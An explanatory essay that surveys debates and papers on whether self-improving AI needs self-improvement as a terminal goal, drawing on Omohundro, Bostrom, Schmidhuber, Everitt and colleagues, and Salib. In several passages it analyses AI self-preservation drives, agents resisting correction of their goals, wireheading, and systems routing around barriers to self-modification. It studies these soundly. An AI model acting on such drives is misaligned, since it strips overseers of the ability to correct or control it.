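# Does a self-improving AI need self-improvement as a terminal goal, or can it be given a general goal of getting things right?

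## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes a better version of itself, which then makes a better one. People who take the idea seriously disagree about what goal the first version would need. Some think its makers would have to build in self-improvement as a goal it pursues for its own sake. Others expect almost any goal to lead to self-improvement, because a more capable system would be better able to reach it. The disagreement also matters for safety, since some critics hold that a system able to get things right in general would also get right what people want from it.

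Suppose a team is building a program that can read its own source code, propose a change, test it and run the new version. They want the program to keep improving itself and to serve people, such as the patients and staff of a hospital whose appointments and drug orders it will manage. The only function left to write is the one that scores outcomes so that the program can choose between them. What should they put in it?

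She could write "become more capable" and hope that good service follows. She could write a goal about the hospital that leaves out self-improvement, and expect the program to work out that improving itself would improve its scheduling. Or she could try "get things right", which seems to cover the program's own code, the drug orders, and what a nurse meant by a hurried request.

Leaving self-improvement out works only if a self-improving system doesn't need it as a terminal goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. Writing "become more capable" works only if that makes sense as a terminal goal, and it leaves open what the system should become more capable of. "Get things right" needs a standard of correctness, which determines whether an action or answer counts as right. For a weather forecast, the standard is the actual weather. For the nurse's request, it is presumably what she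 meant, but something in the program has to make that the standard. The dispute is about whether a general goal of correctness already does so.

There are three questions: whether self-improvement must be a terminal goal, whether it can coherently be one, and whether a general goal of correctness would cover human intentions. People often treat them as one, but answering one doesn't answer the others. If self-improvement follows from almost any goal, the hospital program will improve itself, and so will a program whose only goal is to keep the hospital car park full, but we still don't know whether either will respect what the staff meant. If "become more capable" turns out to be empty as a terminal goal, the programmer has lost one candidate for her blank function, but a system could still improve itself as a means to something else. If a general goal of correctness would cover human intentions,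 that is good news about systems with that goal, but she still doesn't know how to write that goal, or whether a system without it would improve itself any more slowly.

The two questions are linked in only one way. If self-improvement had to be a terminal goal but could not coherently be one, no self-improving AI could exist, and the question of what it would do about human intentions would not arise.

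### The terms

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. A terminal goal is something it pursues for its own sake. If a woman takes a bus to see her sister, catching the bus is instrumental and seeing her sister is, in this example, terminal. We can tell because she would no longer want to catch the bus if her sister cancelled. The same goal can be instrumental for one agent and terminal for another. Most people want money for what it buys, but a miser wants it for its own sake.

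A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, so that an agent can rank its options by expected score. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, describes it, while criticising designs that rely on it, as a function that takes a state of the world and yields a number for how preferable the AI considers that state. To choose an action, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

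EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o an outcome, U(o) the outcome's score and P(o | a) its probability if the agent takes the action. Say the hospital program scores the right drug on time at 10, the right drug late at 4 and the wrong drug at 0. A fast procedure delivers the right drug on time in 80% of cases and the wrong drug in the other 20%, so its expected score is 8. A careful procedure always delivers the right drug, but late half the time, so its expected score is 7. The program picks the fast one. If the programmer had scored the wrong drug at −20, the fast procedure's expected score would have been 4 and the program would have picked the careful one. The program is equally good at prediction in both cases. The function also contains nothing about self-improvement. If the program can rewrite its own code, that action gets an expected score like any other.

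The team's program is a seed AI, the first version, which humans write and which produces later versions by improving itself. Self-improvement is recursive when the program also gets better at making improvements. Ordinary learning is not enough for this. A chess program that studies its own games gets better at chess without getting better at studying. In a recursive process, version one might find a faster way to test changes to its code. Version two could then test more changes in an hour and find one that version one would have missed. Much of the dispute is about what goes into the seed because it is the only version humans write.

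The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal. Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, across a wide range of environments. A chess engine illustrates this on a small scale. If the sign of its scores is reversed, the same search that found strong moves looks just as thoroughly for ways to lose. The usual large-scale example is a superhumanly intelligent machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. The thesis is about which minds are possible, while some of its critics have focused more on which ones engineers are likely to build.

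Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals will pursue some of the same means. *Where I'm at with AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats the stock example of a machine that exists to make coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "You can't make coffee if you're dead". A machine built to make tea or research cancer would have the same reason. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro published the best-known list of such shared means in 2008, and it includes self-improvement. Convergence is compatible with orthogonality because terminal goals can vary almost without limit while the means to them vary much less.

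### Where the dispute took place

Most of the argument took place on blogs and in comment threads between 2012 and 2015. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong, was one party to it. *The Problem*, MIRI's much later introduction to its case, presents AI as a threat to human survival. MIRI's critics included Richard Loosemore, of the mathematical and physical sciences department at Wells College in New York State, and Alexander Kruel, a blogger and self-described layman who posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site where MIRI's ideas had a large following.

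In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. MIRI's writers had told similar stories. Loosemore attacked these stories that year in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Kruel was publishing criticisms of MIRI on his blog. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor who sided with MIRI, replied to Loosemore in a 2013 post there, arguing that a machine could know what people want and have no motive to do it.

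The post drew nearly five hundred comments, including some from Loosemore, Kruel, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. The exchange was unfriendly. Loosemore complained that he had never made the claim Bensinger was answering, and another commenter, after a long series of replies, wasn't sure that he and Bensinger had engaged with each other's ideas at all.

Loosemore's 2014 paper appeared at a spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and took its title from Marcus's example. Loosemore names Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, also of MIRI, as the sources of the scenarios he sets out to debunk. IEET, which had published his earlier essay, ran a version for general readers that July. In 2015 he reposted the paper on LessWrong as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, with a slightly more careful abstract. In the original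 abstract, a badly designed system modifies itself "to make itself safe", while in the repost it ends up "(probably) safer".

Sotala had advocated MIRI's strong claims, but after long discussions in a Facebook group on AI safety he concluded that Loosemore had an important point. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), he accepts part of the criticism and defends a weaker version of MIRI's position.

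### Two uses of the word "goal"

Part of the trouble in the 2013 thread was that people used the word "goal" in two senses. Bensinger used it to mean the outcome a system tends to produce. The commenter who argued with him longest used it to mean a target that is represented inside the system and guides its behaviour. In the second sense, behaviour is only evidence of the goal, so an observer can be wrong about what the goal is.

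The commenter objected that if goals are just outcomes, then volcanoes and protons have them too. Bensinger more or less agreed. He thought one can speak of an earthquake's preferences, but that doing so isn't useful because a mechanical description of the earthquake is equally simple. Talk of goals becomes useful when the mechanism is too complicated to follow but the result is still predictable. A spectator who can't predict any of a chess champion's moves can still predict that the champion will win.

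The commenter then described two machines that go around painting everything blue. They behave identically until somebody installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue to people. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. When their surroundings change in other ways, the first machine always switches to whatever makes the most things look blue to people, and the second always paints. The commenter was willing to say that the first machine had a goal, because it kept changing its actions to reach the same end. He would not say whether the second had the goal of painting things blue or simply painted.

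Bensinger could also describe the button-presser in his own terms. Its instrumental goals had changed with its circumstances and its terminal goal had stayed the same, since one simple terminal goal explained everything it did. But he could not infer this from the outcomes alone, because both machines leave the same blue walls until somebody installs the button. Later in the thread he put the point in terms of dispositions, saying that a system's goal depends on what it would bring about across the many environments one could have placed it in, including ones it never meets. That resolves most of the disagreement, since people on either side would try the same experiment to find out what a machine's goal is. But the experiment needs a situation in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, and with a very capable system the most informative situations might be ones that nobody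 wants to set up.

A system can still represent a goal without acting towards it. Another commenter gave the example of an AI that stores its goal in encrypted form, with a cipher that will take an enormous amount of computing to break. The AI represents the goal from the start, but nothing it does pushes the world towards that goal until it breaks the cipher, which may never happen. Bensinger declined to count a sufficiently well-encrypted goal as a preference. The case is artificial, but it resembles an indirect goal, which matters a good deal here. An indirect goal refers to something the system must still find out, such as what its makers meant.

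What the programmer's questions mean also depends on which use of "goal" a person has in mind. If a goal is a represented target, a system can have an incoherent one, because the programmer can type in an instruction to paint everything red and everything blue. If a goal is an outcome, no such goal exists, because no state of the world would count as reaching it. The question of whether self-improvement is coherent as a terminal goal is therefore mostly about targets. The statement "the AI will have the goal of improving itself" can also sound like a claim about extra code that somebody must write. Kruel heard it roughly that way, but Bensinger meant it as a prediction about what the system would end up doing.

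The ambiguity remained after the thread. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a survey of objections to the argument that AI poses an existential risk, calls "goal-directedness" a vague concept and questions whether economic pressure and training favour the same kind of it. The problem is fairly mild for the hospital team, who can open the file and read the function that scores outcomes. Developers who train a system on examples may find no such function in it, and then they have to infer its goals from its behaviour, much as the button lets us do with the two painting machines.

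## The case that self-improvement has to be built in as a goal

Kruel thought that somebody would have to build self-improvement in. In a comment to Bensinger in the 2013 thread, he started from the claim that goals and abilities go together. He asked how a chess computer could beat people without the terminal goal of achieving checkmate.

Kruel argued that a system needs a coherent and specific goal both to choose actions and to judge changes to itself. An action can only be useful for some purpose, and a change only counts as an improvement if it brings the system closer to its goal. He doubted that a system would work at all if its goal was too vague for it to tell success from failure.

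A chess program that edits its own search routine can play a thousand games against the old version and keep the edit if the new version wins more of them. The rules of chess determine who won each game, so the program doesn't need a definition of intelligence. Suppose its goal were instead to "be more intelligent", and an edit made it quicker at planning but worse at remembering. That goal wouldn't determine whether to keep the edit. Somebody would have to decide how to weigh planning against memory, and which tasks to measure them on. Formal measures of general ability are attempts to specify this.

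Bensinger expected an advanced general intelligence to have the drives on Omohundro's list without anyone programming them. It would want to improve itself, be rational, preserve its utility function, avoid counterfeit utility (a high score with nothing achieved), protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Kruel thought these drives were as vague as "be more intelligent", and closer to "being better at mathematics than Terence Tao" than to winning at chess. He concluded that they were additional complexity that somebody would have to design and get right.

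Another self-described layman in the thread thought any learning system that works must already have something like the listed drives to improve, to be rational and to keep its goal, because a program that can't find patterns, draw sound inferences or stick to its objective would do worse than targeted advertising software. Self-preservation, in this view, follows from the task instead. This partly supports Kruel, since engineers do have to build the parts that learn and infer. But Kruel's argument requires the drives to be goals, and a program can draw inferences without having that as a goal.

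### Chess and mathematics

Humans did not evolve to play chess or do mathematics, yet Kruel thought a machine mathematician would be much harder to build than a chess machine. (He wrote the reverse in his comment, but his explanation only makes sense this way round.) Both have unambiguous rules, but mathematics has no definition of winning. How far AI gets with a skill therefore depends partly on how hard people find it to define success at it.

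Claude Shannon had picked chess for much the same reason. In *Programming a computer for playing chess*, first presented in March 1949, he called the chess machine an ideal one to start with because the problem is "sharply defined" in both its moves and its ultimate goal, checkmate. He was also interested in problems, such as designing filters, whose solutions range from best to worst instead of being right or wrong. A machine that designed good filters would be worth having even if they weren't always the best possible. So a test of success only has to rank two attempts, even if the problem has no definite end point like checkmate.

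Mathematics has part of such a test. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but it can't so easily check whether the theorem is interesting. The commenter who had divided up the drives pointed out that a program with no guidance on what is interesting could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 1.1 + 1 = 2.1, then that 1.2 + 1 = 2.2, and so on indefinitely. The commenter's remedy was to give it labelled examples. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant distinguishes "theoryful" tasks, whose rules people can write down in advance, from "theoryless" ones, whose rules a system has to learn from data. If interesting mathematics is theoryless, a program could still learn a rough test for it from theorems that mathematicians have marked as interesting, though the test would have whatever faults the examples have. That weakens Kruel's argument, because people can sometimes supply a test for something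 they can't define.

Bensinger replied to the chess example that humans win at chess without having winning as a terminal goal, and that evolution didn't design them for chess either. He saw no reason to expect a superintelligence to generalise less easily than a human. Kruel answered that biological evolution was only part of the explanation, because culture, education and incentives from other players had "programmed" people to be able to win and to care about winning. He admitted that he didn't know how this works, and asked whether a seed AI would get the same constant feedback from its surroundings.

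I think Bensinger is right that the goal doesn't have to be terminal. A man who plays chess for money wants checkmate only because he wants the money, and he may play very well. But he has to know what checkmate is to choose a move or tell whether his practice is working. The example therefore supports only a weaker version of Kruel's claim, that competence needs a definite target, which can be instrumental.

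### Qucks and the road to Atlantis

Asked what he meant by a vague or incoherent goal, Kruel gave two more examples, cats and "qucks". Evolution produced cats, which are immensely complex, without having them as a goal. An expected utility maximizer asked to produce something similar could search for it deliberately. It can think ahead, and it can reach designs that evolution could not reach because the intermediate forms would not survive. But if it were asked for qucks instead, it could not use these advantages, because nobody knows what a quck is and so nobody can write the function that would score one candidate above another.

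The other example is a self-driving car that has to find the shortest route between Gotham City and Atlantis. Better route-finding software wouldn't help, nor would software that improves route-finding software, because there is no distance to shorten. Kruel thought people made the same mistake when they talked about a machine optimizing its own optimization. He said most of the difficulty lies in defining what to optimize, and compared optimizing without that definition to giving a perfect scientist a hypothesis that makes no predictions.

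"Be more intelligent" seems closer to the qucks than to Atlantis. Atlantis doesn't exist, but people can recognise some clear cases of one system being more intelligent than another, even if they can't say where the boundaries are. Still, a seed AI given only that instruction would have little idea what to do next.

One commenter replied that the programmer doesn't have to write that instruction, but does have to write the part that makes a new copy of the AI and proves that the copy shares its goals, and the part that tries things until something works and then figures out why. The AI notices that it models the world better after certain actions, and that better models get it more paperclips. It then takes those actions more often, without trying to become intelligent.

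This seems right to me as far as the goal is concerned, and Kruel's own example supports it. Evolution had no definition of a cat, and no definition of intelligence when it produced human brains. It selected for leaving descendants, and intelligence spread where it helped with that. Kruel objected that the AI would be looking for something in particular, but a paperclip maximizer is looking for paperclips, which people can define. The reply does leave a lot to build. Proving that a rewritten program has the same goals as the old one is hard, and so is "figure out why it worked". Kruel could fairly call that complexity too, but it is in the system's abilities, and the programmer would face it whatever goal she wrote.

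Bensinger answered more bluntly that a goal which can't motivate a system to do anything is "decor". He cared about whether failing to make a powerful system friendly to humans would also stop it from optimizing for anything. There is no reason to think it would. Suppose a programmer labels some pictures "quck" on a whim, with no idea what a quck is, and trains a program to produce more like them. The program now has a definite but senseless test, and it can get better at passing it. A muddled instruction can leave a machine idle, as Kruel expected, but it can also give the machine a clear goal that nobody chose.

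### If the drives have to be designed

If Kruel is right, there is less reason to fear that an AI will overpower humanity. Its builders would have had to specify what success means for self-improvement, self-protection and everything else the job requires, all of which are hard to specify, yet have failed to specify the task they wanted done. He compared this to a self-driving car that is perfectly good at not destroying itself in a crash but somehow maximizes the number of people it runs over. On this view, anyone able to specify self-improvement could also specify doing what people mean. Kruel said he would agree with Bensinger about the risks if drives such as self-improvement and self-protection were much easier to create than a seed AI that uses its resources to solve a specific problem.

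This consequence follows only if each drive needs separate work. Bensinger replied that a complex phenomenon can follow from a simple hypothesis, so builders who gave a system one ordinary goal might get several drives without aiming for any of them. He argued this for self-preservation and resources by asking whether a machine with general abilities far beyond ours would be indifferent to either. To answer Kruel, he most needed to argue for the drive to self-improve, but in that comment he took it as given because a self-improving AI was the hypothetical under discussion.

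I find the second problem more serious because it comes from Kruel's own account of why some skills are hard to build. Even if the builders have to specify everything, they can measure whether a change to the code makes it faster or lets it solve more problems. But to find out whether the hospital program did what a nurse meant, they have to ask the nurse, who may be busy or may not have thought about the case. Bensinger similarly wrote that people can easily put a machine in a feedback loop that rewards it for being smarter, but not in one that rewards increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. If skills are hard to build when success is hard to define, doing what people mean should be harder to build than getting better at programming. A team could therefore build an AI that gets better at programming but doesn't do what people mean.

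Bensinger also told Kruel to notice when he switched between saying that nobody could easily build a superintelligence and saying that one would probably be safe if somebody did. Kruel answered that the difficulty had always been one of his arguments for expecting safety. That argument fails because difficulty lowers the total risk only by making the machine less likely to be built. It isn't evidence about how the machine would behave if somebody succeeded. Kruel more or less accepted this elsewhere, saying that the kind of AI Bensinger had in mind was a risk by definition, and that if such an AI was likely, humanity would probably go extinct unless the AI cared about human values. But he disputed that research would produce that kind of AI, and he thought the burden of proof lay with people who expected the drives to emerge without being built in.

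### Trained systems and the need for a test

The post *self-improvement-executors are not goal-maximizers* makes a similar case about trained systems. Let G be a goal, such as getting every patient the right drug on time. A team could build a system S0 that accomplishes G, a system S1 that builds S0, or a system S2 that builds S1. The post argues that someone has to specify the behaviours that lead S2 to build a suitable S1. Telling S2 to accomplish G and leaving it to work out the rest, as some people think they can, isn't enough according to the post, because agents carry out behaviours that accomplish goals, and people describe them as maximizing goals because it is simpler. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, is one way to specify those behaviours, but it doesn't give the system an inherent goal.

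The post was a response to the idea of building AIs that want to be shut down, as a tripwire for dangerous self-improvement. If a team rewards a system for shutting itself down, the system learns the action that caused shutdown in training. If the team then removes that action but leaves another route to shutdown, the system is no more likely to take it than to do anything else. A system trained to improve itself in one way might similarly do nothing once it had exhausted that method.

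This goes further than Kruel, who required only a sufficiently definite goal, whereas the post argues that even an exact statement of G is not enough. But the post doesn't test this with an experiment, and how far trained behaviour carries over to new situations probably differs a lot between systems. Its author also thinks that AI self-improvement is possible, and that specifying S2 can in some sense be easier than specifying S0 directly. Even if developers do have to train the behaviours that make up self-improvement, the resulting system need not pursue self-improvement for its own sake, just as a nurse who had to learn to check doses still checks them for the patient's sake.

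Kruel was right that a system can't improve itself on purpose without some way to tell better from worse. The hospital program's terminal goal can provide one. The program should install a new version of itself when

EU(install the new version) > EU(keep the old version)

where both sides use the same scores for drugs delivered and drugs delayed, and intelligence appears in neither. In practice the old version has to estimate both sides, and its estimates may be bad, so it needs evidence. It could run both versions on last month's appointments and see which one does better.

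The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes present-day self-improving agents, which generally edit their own code, test the variants and keep the changes that perform better. Their improvement usually slows or stalls once they have learned everything a fixed benchmark or test suite can distinguish. The Cambridge researchers and their collaborators at NVIDIA and Flower Labs have proposed a method for getting past this limit. The hospital program would reach the same limit once two versions both handled every appointment in last month's records perfectly. Choosing between them would then require harder cases, which the program's makers could supply or the program might learn to produce itself. Neither would require changing its terminal goal.

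## The case that self-improvement follows from almost any goal

A system can improve itself if it has a test for telling better from worse, but it also needs a reason to do so. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any goal provides one. Some changes to a system's software or hardware would help it reach its goals over its entire future, so it should look hard for them and study itself so that it can distinguish them from damaging ones.

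The argument assumes that a system takes whatever action it expects to serve its goal best. Changing its own code is one of the actions open to it, and some changes would make all its later actions more effective, so the system makes those changes. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the goal is, so the conclusion should hold for the car park program as much as for the hospital program. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) used a chess robot as his example and expected the same of neural networks, theorem provers and every other design discussed there.

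Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, treated self-improvement as one case of instrumental convergence. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, so he expected "many types of intelligent agent" to pursue self-improvement. That is a weaker claim than Omohundro's "almost all". Bostrom also avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and nobody would say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though most have good reasons to. The example also helps answer Kruel's objection that somebody would have to design each drive, since people who can plan don't need a separate urge to file taxes.

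The claim that self-improvement follows from almost any goal is more plausible when limited to goals that concern only the world outside the system, which is the kind the hospital programmer would probably write. It can't hold for almost any way of scoring what happens, because for every function that counts paperclips, there is another that counts them the same way but subtracts a huge penalty whenever the machine edits itself.

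### When an upgrade is worth it

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It makes one box a day and has ten days left. It could spend two days installing an upgrade, making nothing in the meantime, and then make two boxes a day for the other eight. Upgrading gives it 16 boxes and carrying on gives it 10, so it upgrades, even though upgrading isn't part of its goal.

With T days left, upgrading yields 2(T − 2) boxes and carrying on yields T. Upgrading is better only if

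2(T − 2) > T, or T > 4

With four days left, both plans produce four boxes, and with three days left, the machine would make one fewer box by upgrading. It therefore has no reason to upgrade when four or fewer days remain.

The upgrade might also destroy the goal and leave a machine that makes no paperclips. If the goal survives with probability p, the upgrade has an expected yield of 16p boxes, which exceeds 10 only if p is above 0.625. A longer horizon lowers that threshold, but never below one half for an upgrade that doubles output. A bigger gain justifies more risk, so if the upgrade multiplied output by ten, the machine should accept it whenever p is above 0.125.

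Now suppose that the machine can buy further upgrades on the same terms, each taking two days and doubling output again.

| Upgrades | Days left for production | Boxes if the goal always survives | Expected boxes if each upgrade has a 70% chance of preserving the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

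If upgrades are safe, the machine has no reason to install more than three. If they are only 70% likely to be safe, it should stop after two. A machine with upgrading as its terminal goal would install all five and make no paperclips.

A failed upgrade can make an agent work against its original goal. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. If a failed upgrade made the paperclip machine destroy 16 boxes that somebody else had made, the machine would need a probability of success of about 0.81 before going ahead.

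Bostrom also argued that the value of self-improvement depends on an agent's situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own, and learning takes time, storage and processing power. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. But an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value its own improvement very highly. Modest goals weaken the reason to improve but don't always remove it. Bostrom pointed out that an agent asked for exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check its count, provided it had no better use for them.

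Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent any of this by denying a system access to its code, because the system would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against editing itself, it might build a second agent to run the modified computations. He called it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving, which seems too strong. If getting round the barrier took the paperclip machine three extra days, upgrading would yield 10 boxes, the same as carrying on. A barrier can therefore work if getting round it takes long enough to cancel the gain from upgrading, although a more capable system would presumably get round it faster.

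### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that improves itself only as a means. Its goal is a utility function that the designer supplies. In the standard version this is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here t is the present moment, r(t) is the reward at that moment, T is the end of the machine's life and E is the expected value given its situation. The designer could use a different function, such as one that gives more weight to the worst case than to the average.

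The initial code has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be an ordinary, fairly poor learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the environment, the utility function and how much computation every action takes, including the search itself. It looks for a change to the code and a proof that making the change now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the change, which may also replace the proof searcher.

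If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the comparison includes better rewrites that it might find later. A small speed-up that would stop it from ever finding a much larger one would fail the test. Schmidhuber described rewrites that pass this test as globally optimal, meaning the best available given the axioms, the machine's resources and the way it began its search.

The utility function u doesn't include self-improvement. If u counted drugs delivered on time, the machine would rewrite itself when it could prove that doing so would deliver more on time. At least in theory, then, a self-improving system doesn't need self-improvement as a terminal goal.

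Such a system is still not easy to build, because somebody has to write the axioms and the proof searcher. The demand for proof also excludes many real improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never be able to justify some useful rewrites. It will also miss rewrites whose proofs take too long to find. The hospital program would need axioms about nurses and patients strong enough to prove how a rewrite would affect them, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing those. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system named after Schmidhuber's, tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help.

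### Which agents keep their goals

A system that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite its goal. Omohundro expected that it wouldn't, because an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. If the paperclip machine came to want staples, it would make fewer paperclips, which counts against the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this reasoning holds.

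In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function or the policy (a rule for picking actions) that it will have at the next step. It can make any such change at any time. The utility functions score only events in the world, so an agent neither gains nor loses anything merely by editing itself.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

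A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. After the command, every step scores 1. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, its total is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This comes to 10 if γ is 0.9, and no way of playing chess can score higher. Everitt and colleagues proved that switching to the constant function is always an optimal choice for an agent of this kind. They warned that the agent might then act only to survive so that it keeps receiving its perfect score.

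An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if it would always keep its present policy. Its predictions are the same whether or not it edits itself, so it is indifferent to doing so. It might accidentally type the command to edit itself or damage its own circuits.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that its later actions will come from whatever policy it installs now. It foresees that running the command would leave its future self with no reason to win at chess. That result is bad by its present utility function, so it doesn't run the command. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. It may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but not in ways that make it perform worse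 by that function.

An agent therefore preserves its goal only if it foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current goal. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it will judge this way. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and what follows from them, which no real system fully does. And it doesn't cover an agent that keeps its utility function but tampers with the chess program to make it report wins. Omohundro thought that whether an agent would do this depends on how its goal is worded. A robot whose goal is a high number in the register that counts its wins can change the number, but it would have to play if its goal were to win actual games.

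Even a realistic agent may sometimes change its goal. It might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Omohundro and Bostrom also discussed commitments. If people could inspect the paperclip machine's goals, it might add a terminal goal of keeping its promises so that they would trade with it. It would give up part of its old goal because it expected to produce more paperclips that way.

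Goal preservation is desirable only if the goal is right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic agent with a badly written utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant it to learn their values through gradual changes to its utility function, it will have an incentive to switch the learning off.

An agent may be unable to prove that its successor can be trusted. Suppose it acts only when it can prove in a formal system S that the action is safe, and wants a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check every future action of a more capable successor in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever S proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. It shows that if S can prove "if S proves X, then X is true", then S can already prove X. A consistent S can't prove every statement,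 so it can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable. The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The obstacle prevents certainty, but the paperclip machine needs only a probability above 0.625, which testing might provide. Small risks still add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that it survives a hundred rewrites is about 37%.

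### Whether an AI would fear its successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI able to improve itself would usually find the risk too high. People who fear advanced AI usually rely on the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the claim that alignment, getting a system to pursue what its maker wants, is hard. Salib accepts all three and argues that they apply whether the maker is a human or an AI. For example, an AI built to make paperclips might create a more capable system to collect steel, and that system might dismantle the hardware the first AI runs on.

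Salib argues that an AI can create a rival even if it gives its successor the same goal. If the first AI values only the paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will value only its own, and the two will compete for metal. He thinks training tends to produce such goals, because an AI would learn little from a reward that arrived whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip.

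Even if the AI avoids this by retraining itself with the same scoring function its makers used, it may have learned to pursue something other than what the function measures. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. An AI rewarded for making paperclips could likewise have come to value bending metal. Retraining might produce a successor that preferred to cast paperclips. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. The first AI also couldn't simply copy its liking for bending into the successor, because that goal would be spread over billions of parameters that no one, including the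 AI, could yet interpret.

Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AIs become able to see this danger, improve themselves and align a successor. He expects them to see the danger first, because most people can follow the argument, far fewer can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Deliberate self-improvement also seems to require recognising the risk, since an agent has to know that it has goals before it can try to get better at achieving them. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human-level AI, at least if the AIs get their way, and resume once they can align their successors. If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AIs wouldn't need to pause, but then people would probably have solved it as well.

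An AI with an easily copied goal faces less risk in creating a successor. Salib accepts that two systems which both value every paperclip in the universe, whoever makes it, would have matching goals. An agent with an explicit utility function about the world, like those in Omohundro's argument, can write that function into its successor. It would still have some doubt about the successor's commitment to the goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, notes that a system with many copies will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment than of theirs. Still, Salib's argument is strongest for trained networks whose goals nobody can read.

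Not every improvement involves retraining either. Salib agrees that it would be less risky for an AI to improve only its hardware. But he objects that the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice, and that thinking much faster might give it new priorities. An AI could instead rent more computing power or write better software tools, and neither would require a factory or a change to what it had learned to value.

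An AI also has to weigh the danger of upgrading against what would happen if it didn't. Salib observes that people are likely to stop running an AI once they have built a better one. If the paperclip machine's owners will replace it after three days whatever it does, it has too little time to benefit from the upgrade. But if upgrading would keep it running for all ten days, it should compare 16p with 3, and upgrading is worthwhile if p is above about 0.19.

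Salib's prediction also concerns AIs that decide for themselves whether to improve. He sets aside narrow systems that people use as tools for improving AI, and a company that retrains a model doesn't need the model's consent. AI could therefore keep improving at the same rate even if he is right about the incentives.

Salib's argument shows that self-improvement doesn't follow automatically from having a goal and the ability to improve, but it doesn't support the view that self-improvement has to be a terminal goal. His AI holds off on improving itself only while doing so would put its goal at risk. An AI that valued greater capability for its own sake would have less reason to wait, so building in that goal would weaken the restraint he is counting on.

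### Systems without a fixed goal

These arguments assume that the system has a terminal goal and that the goal lasts long enough to plan around, which may not be true of advanced systems. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* limits its argument to a future design whose utility function assigns value to states of the world, and explicitly excludes reinforcement learners whose only goal is to maximize expected reward. Such a learner might take over its own reward signal, and it might never become superintelligent because it doesn't model itself and so can't improve its own hardware.

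Omohundro thought that powerful systems would come to have a coherent utility function even if they started without one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend money traveling in circles indefinitely and end up no better off. Competitors can exploit preferences like these. A system that examined its own design would find such weaknesses and remove the ones it could fix without using too many resources. It would end up behaving as if it were maximizing a single utility function.

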